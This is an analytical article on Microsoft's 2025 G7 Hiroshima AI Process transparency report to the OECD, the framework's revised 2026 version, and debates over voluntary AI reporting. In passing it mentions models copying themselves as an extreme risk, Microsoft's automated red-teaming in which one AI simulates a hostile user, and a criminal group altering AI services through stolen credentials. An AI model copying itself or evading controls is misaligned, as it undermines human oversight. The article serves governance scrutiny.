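The OECD published Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) on 15 April. Microsoft answered every question, most of them at length.

Asked about "unreasonable risks", Microsoft didn't define the term. It described three "tracked high-risk capabilities" that it looks for in its most capable models:

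- substantial help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- substantial help with highly disruptive cyberattacks;
- the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research.

Microsoft volunteered this information, since none of the questions cover it. Its list includes many of the extreme risks listed in the Code's first action, but not the risk of models copying themselves.

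Microsoft also classifies uses of AI and places specific limits on "restricted" ones. Its Office of Responsible AI reviews "sensitive" uses, which could affect people's safety, rights or life opportunities. "Unsupported" uses are those that Microsoft did not design or evaluate a system for, or that it advises customers to avoid.

Microsoft may release models rated low or medium risk for the tracked capabilities with appropriate safeguards. Models rated high or critical need further review and stronger protections first. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until it can. This promise is firmer than anything in the Code, but Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient. It named no outsider with a say in that decision and disclosed no model's rating, so the public would have trouble telling whether it had kept the promise.

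Microsoft described manual and automated red-teaming. A central red team, independent of the product teams, tests the systems that Microsoft considers high-risk, while product teams generally test the rest. Much of the measurement is automated. One AI model simulates a hostile user talking to the system under test, and another scores the conversations using instructions from human experts. Staff compare the scores with human judgements and adjust the instructions where the two differ.

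Microsoft acknowledged "numerous limitations" in current evaluations and wrote that many popular benchmarks translate poorly to real use, but it gave no results from its own tests. It also wrote that outside experts help evaluate the tracked capabilities "as appropriate", without naming any of them or reporting what they found. The Code calls for independent external testing, but readers cannot judge from this answer how independent the testing was.

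In its answers on incidents, Microsoft said that all of its AI incidents in 2024 involved people trying to misuse its products or get around their security, and that none resulted from a malfunction or harmless use. Microsoft did not say how many incidents there were or what qualified as one. It is unclear, for example, whether it would have counted a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice to someone who asked in good faith. Microsoft described one case in detail, which was already in court records. A criminal group had used stolen customer credentials to enter AI services, altered what the services could do and resold access to them. Microsoft sued, and named four of the developers in February 2025.

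Microsoft also reported that more than 540 employees worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. It said staff referred 396 sensitive cases for internal review in 2024, and 77% of those involved generative AI. Microsoft cautioned that a rising number of cases is not in itself a sign of success.

Its most informative example is Smart Impression, a tool that drafts summaries of radiologists' findings. An early trial covered 40,000 reports by more than 100 radiologists. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with no more than minor edits. The main danger was that the tool would make up findings or leave them out. The team developed a way to measure such errors, but Microsoft published only the acceptance rates. These suggest that the drafts were useful, but they don't measure how often an error got past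 a radiologist.

Microsoft disclosed less about training data, which the Code's eleventh action covers. It wrote that its model documentation typically includes "high level information" about sources. It also said that rights holders have "no basis in copyright law" to prevent AI training on works that are publicly available or lawfully accessed, though it honours some machine-readable requests not to use a site. Many rights holders would dispute that legal claim. EU law lets them opt out of commercial text and data mining, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs.

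### From a Code action to an answer

Microsoft's most useful answer concerns the Code's seventh action, on helping users recognise AI-generated content. The question was whether and how the organisation uses provenance, labelling or watermarking mechanisms.

Microsoft's reply listed specific products and dates. In 2021, it co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops an open standard for recording where content came from. By 2023, it was attaching signed records of origin to images made with OpenAI's DALL-E models in its products, including Bing Image Creator and Microsoft Paint. These records can go missing from a file, so in September 2024 Microsoft also added an invisible watermark to DALL-E images from its Azure OpenAI Service. It wrote that the watermark survives resizing and cropping.

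Outsiders can check much of this by generating an image and inspecting the file. However, Microsoft gave no figures in its answer on how often detection fails and described no equivalent mark for generated text or speech.

When asked whether it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks, Microsoft answered only "yes". That answer does not show whether it studies AI failures systematically or only reads about them occasionally, mainly because the form asked for no more detail. Microsoft gave more detail later in the report, saying, for instance, that when it confirms a problem in one AI service, it opens cases for other services that use similar models.

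### How much was new

The three tracked capabilities, the risk ratings and the promise to pause all come from Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in February 2025. That framework grew out of safety commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other organisations made in May 2024.

Much of the other material seems to come from a draft of Microsoft's 2025 transparency report. One answer refers readers to "the Measurement section earlier in this report", but the OECD's questionnaire has no such section. Both reports also contain the same phrase about coherent governance that can "help accelerate adoption". Some of the 2024 figures may have appeared first on the OECD's site, but Microsoft was probably going to publish them soon anyway.

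The answers on security look more like original work, because they follow the OECD's sub-questions one by one. Microsoft wrote, in useful but general terms, that its red teams assume an attacker already has inside access, that it encrypts model weights in storage and in transit, and that it reviews its security standards at least once a year.

Reusing text is acceptable, since one purpose of a common framework is to save companies from writing everything twice, but it makes the report weak evidence that the Code changed what Microsoft does. Microsoft linked its new policies on models to the 2024 safety commitments and to its preparations for the EU's AI Act, and did not credit any particular practice to the Code.

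On the Issues barely covered the filing. Hutson and Crampton did not name the Hiroshima process in their June 2025 post about the transparency report, although Microsoft had reported to the OECD only two months earlier.

### The OECD's analysis of the first round

OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists all the organizations that filed the first 19 reports. Besides Microsoft and the other large American developers, they included Japanese technology and telecommunications companies such as NEC, NTT and KDDI, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs and some very small firms. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, filed a twentieth report in May.

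In September 2025, Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed those 20 reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?*. The OECD now says in *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its introduction to the scheme, that they analysed 25. This seems to be a mistake, because the OECD's public list shows that the last five reports of 2025 appeared between October and December, after the analysis.

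The OECD (2025) announced in a press release on the findings that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Many organisations described increasingly sophisticated testing, and larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. Watermarks and other technical marks of origin were still rare outside some large firms, so Microsoft's strongest answer covered a subject on which many others had little to report.

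The analysis is based on what organisations wrote about themselves, so it cannot establish that their systems became safer. The sample was also small and consisted of volunteers. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a commentary for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted that the reports varied widely and attributed this partly to the questionnaire's loose structure.

Craig commented in the press release, which EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reproduced in *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. She said that the framework could "play a valuable role by streamlining the reporting process" and later help organisations align on new reporting expectations. Like Crampton, she stressed the convenience of common reporting. She did not suggest that the reports could lead to mutual recognition.

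### What version 2.0 changed

In February 2026, while the OECD was revising the framework, Microsoft co-hosted a discussion of it in New Delhi with the OECD, the Japanese communications ministry and the Indian technology company Infosys (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, 2026). Organisations from seven countries then tested a new version, which the OECD launched in Paris on 28 May.

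Version 2.0 keeps the seven themes but changes how organisations respond. Model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI can now concentrate on the questions relevant to their role. Several questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. The new version also includes direct questions about AI agents, which are systems that can use tools and act with some independence. The OECD said in its press release that it particularly wanted to make reporting easier for small and medium-sized companies (OECD, 2026).

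These changes resemble some of the recommendations Bogen and colleagues made in January. They wanted separate guidance for developers and deployers, and a mix of structured and open questions. They also wanted organisations to disclose whether parts of their reports had been independently audited, by whom, and with what findings. The OECD did not include audits among the main changes it announced.

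The tick boxes make it easier to count practices, though a tick shows only that an organisation says it does something. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or deploy AI agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Twenty of those reported specific practices for identifying risks from agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data available to the agent, rather than just the model. The first version had no direct questions about agents, so such a comparison would have been much harder in 2025.

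Microsoft helped develop the new version through "an OECD-led informal task force", according to an On the Issues post about its third annual transparency report, Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026). The reference takes up part of one sentence, and the post mentions neither the Code nor Microsoft's own filings. Still, readers of the blog could now learn that the framework existed and that Microsoft had helped develop it.

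The same post shows that the 2025 report quickly went out of date. Microsoft had reorganised its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook behind many of its 2025 answers, around models, platforms and applications. It was also paying more attention to agents, for example by controlling which tools they can use and monitoring what they do. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) adds that the company had started a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities.

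### Who reported in 2026

More than 50 organisations, including Microsoft, pledged to use version 2.0. Microsoft kept its pledge, and the OECD published the company's second report on 2 October 2026. The same batch of 31 reports included those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Salesforce.

Nine of the 31 came from French organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP. No French organisation had reported in 2025. France's G7 presidency in 2026 probably helped with recruitment. At least 15 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 reported again.

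By 19 November, fewer than half of the organisations on the OECD's list of pledges had published a report using the new version. Those without one included Mistral AI, Capgemini and Zalando. The OECD had originally encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September to be included in its next analysis, but its *Inside AI risk management*, published in late November, gives the cut-off as 15 January 2027.

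### Does one report serve several sets of rules?

Microsoft's main argument for the framework has been that it could make national rules more compatible. Ségerie and Salter tested a version of this claim in *Bridging frameworks*, a September 2026 post on the OECD's blog. They drew on a comparison by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, of version 2.0, the EU's AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

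CeSIA found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 are about topics the EU rules also cover. Of those questions, 58%, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly with the EU requirements.

Companies that already comply with EU law can save work by reusing their evidence in a Hiroshima report. It is less clear that completing a Hiroshima report saves work on EU compliance. The percentages measure how much of the questionnaire overlaps with EU rules, not how much of EU law a company would satisfy by completing it, so a company could answer every question and still have most of its legal work left to do.

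The OECD states in its disclaimer that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". No regulator has to accept a report in place of its own requirements.

So far EU law seems to have influenced the reports more than the framework has influenced EU law, the reverse of what Microsoft had hoped for. Hersey noticed that companies in the first round emphasised EU legislation as a source of their approach to governance, and Microsoft's report fits that pattern.

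### Criticisms and replies

The reports are only as reliable as the organisations that write them. Bogen and colleagues found that companies under intense public scrutiny may rely on documents they have already chosen to publish and give less detail, even though they have the staff to give more. They added that observers and companies might come to see the reports as another compliance exercise or as public relations.

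Microsoft's 2025 report refers to some outside checks. An independent assessor had certified Microsoft 365 Copilot under ISO/IEC 42001, and by 2026 the certification extended to products such as GitHub Copilot. But this kind of certificate covers how a company manages AI, and does not confirm the report's other answers or show that a particular model is safe.

The OECD replies that the framework has a different purpose. Jerry Sheehan, its director for science, technology and innovation, said in the September 2025 press release that voluntary reporting provides common reference points, which can spread good practice and reduce regulatory fragmentation. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) similarly describes the aim as making companies' measures transparent and comparable. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the reports, since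 journalists, customers and researchers can check public answers, but it does not address the complaint that nobody is responsible for checking them.

Companies' support for comparison also has limits. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 organisations that had taken part in the first round and suggested ranking or scoring the reports. The suggestion met with objections, according to Bogen and colleagues. Scores based on unverified answers could mislead, and might reward good writing over good practice. But without scores or audits, a company with weak safeguards risks little by filing a polished report.

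The lack of penalties is harder to fix in a voluntary scheme, because a company that dislikes the terms can leave. Bogen and colleagues instead suggested that governments and large customers count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. This could give companies a commercial reason to report, though buyers would still need a way to tell meaningful reports from empty ones.

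The G7 may also lose interest as its presidency changes hands, though the evidence is mixed. The OECD launched version 2.0 at an industry event on the margins of a G7 ministerial meeting, a modest setting for something the G7 had requested, but the French presidency issued its own press release. Awareness outside government is also patchy. About half of the 110 respondents to Bogen and colleagues' survey had some familiarity with the framework but did not know it in detail.
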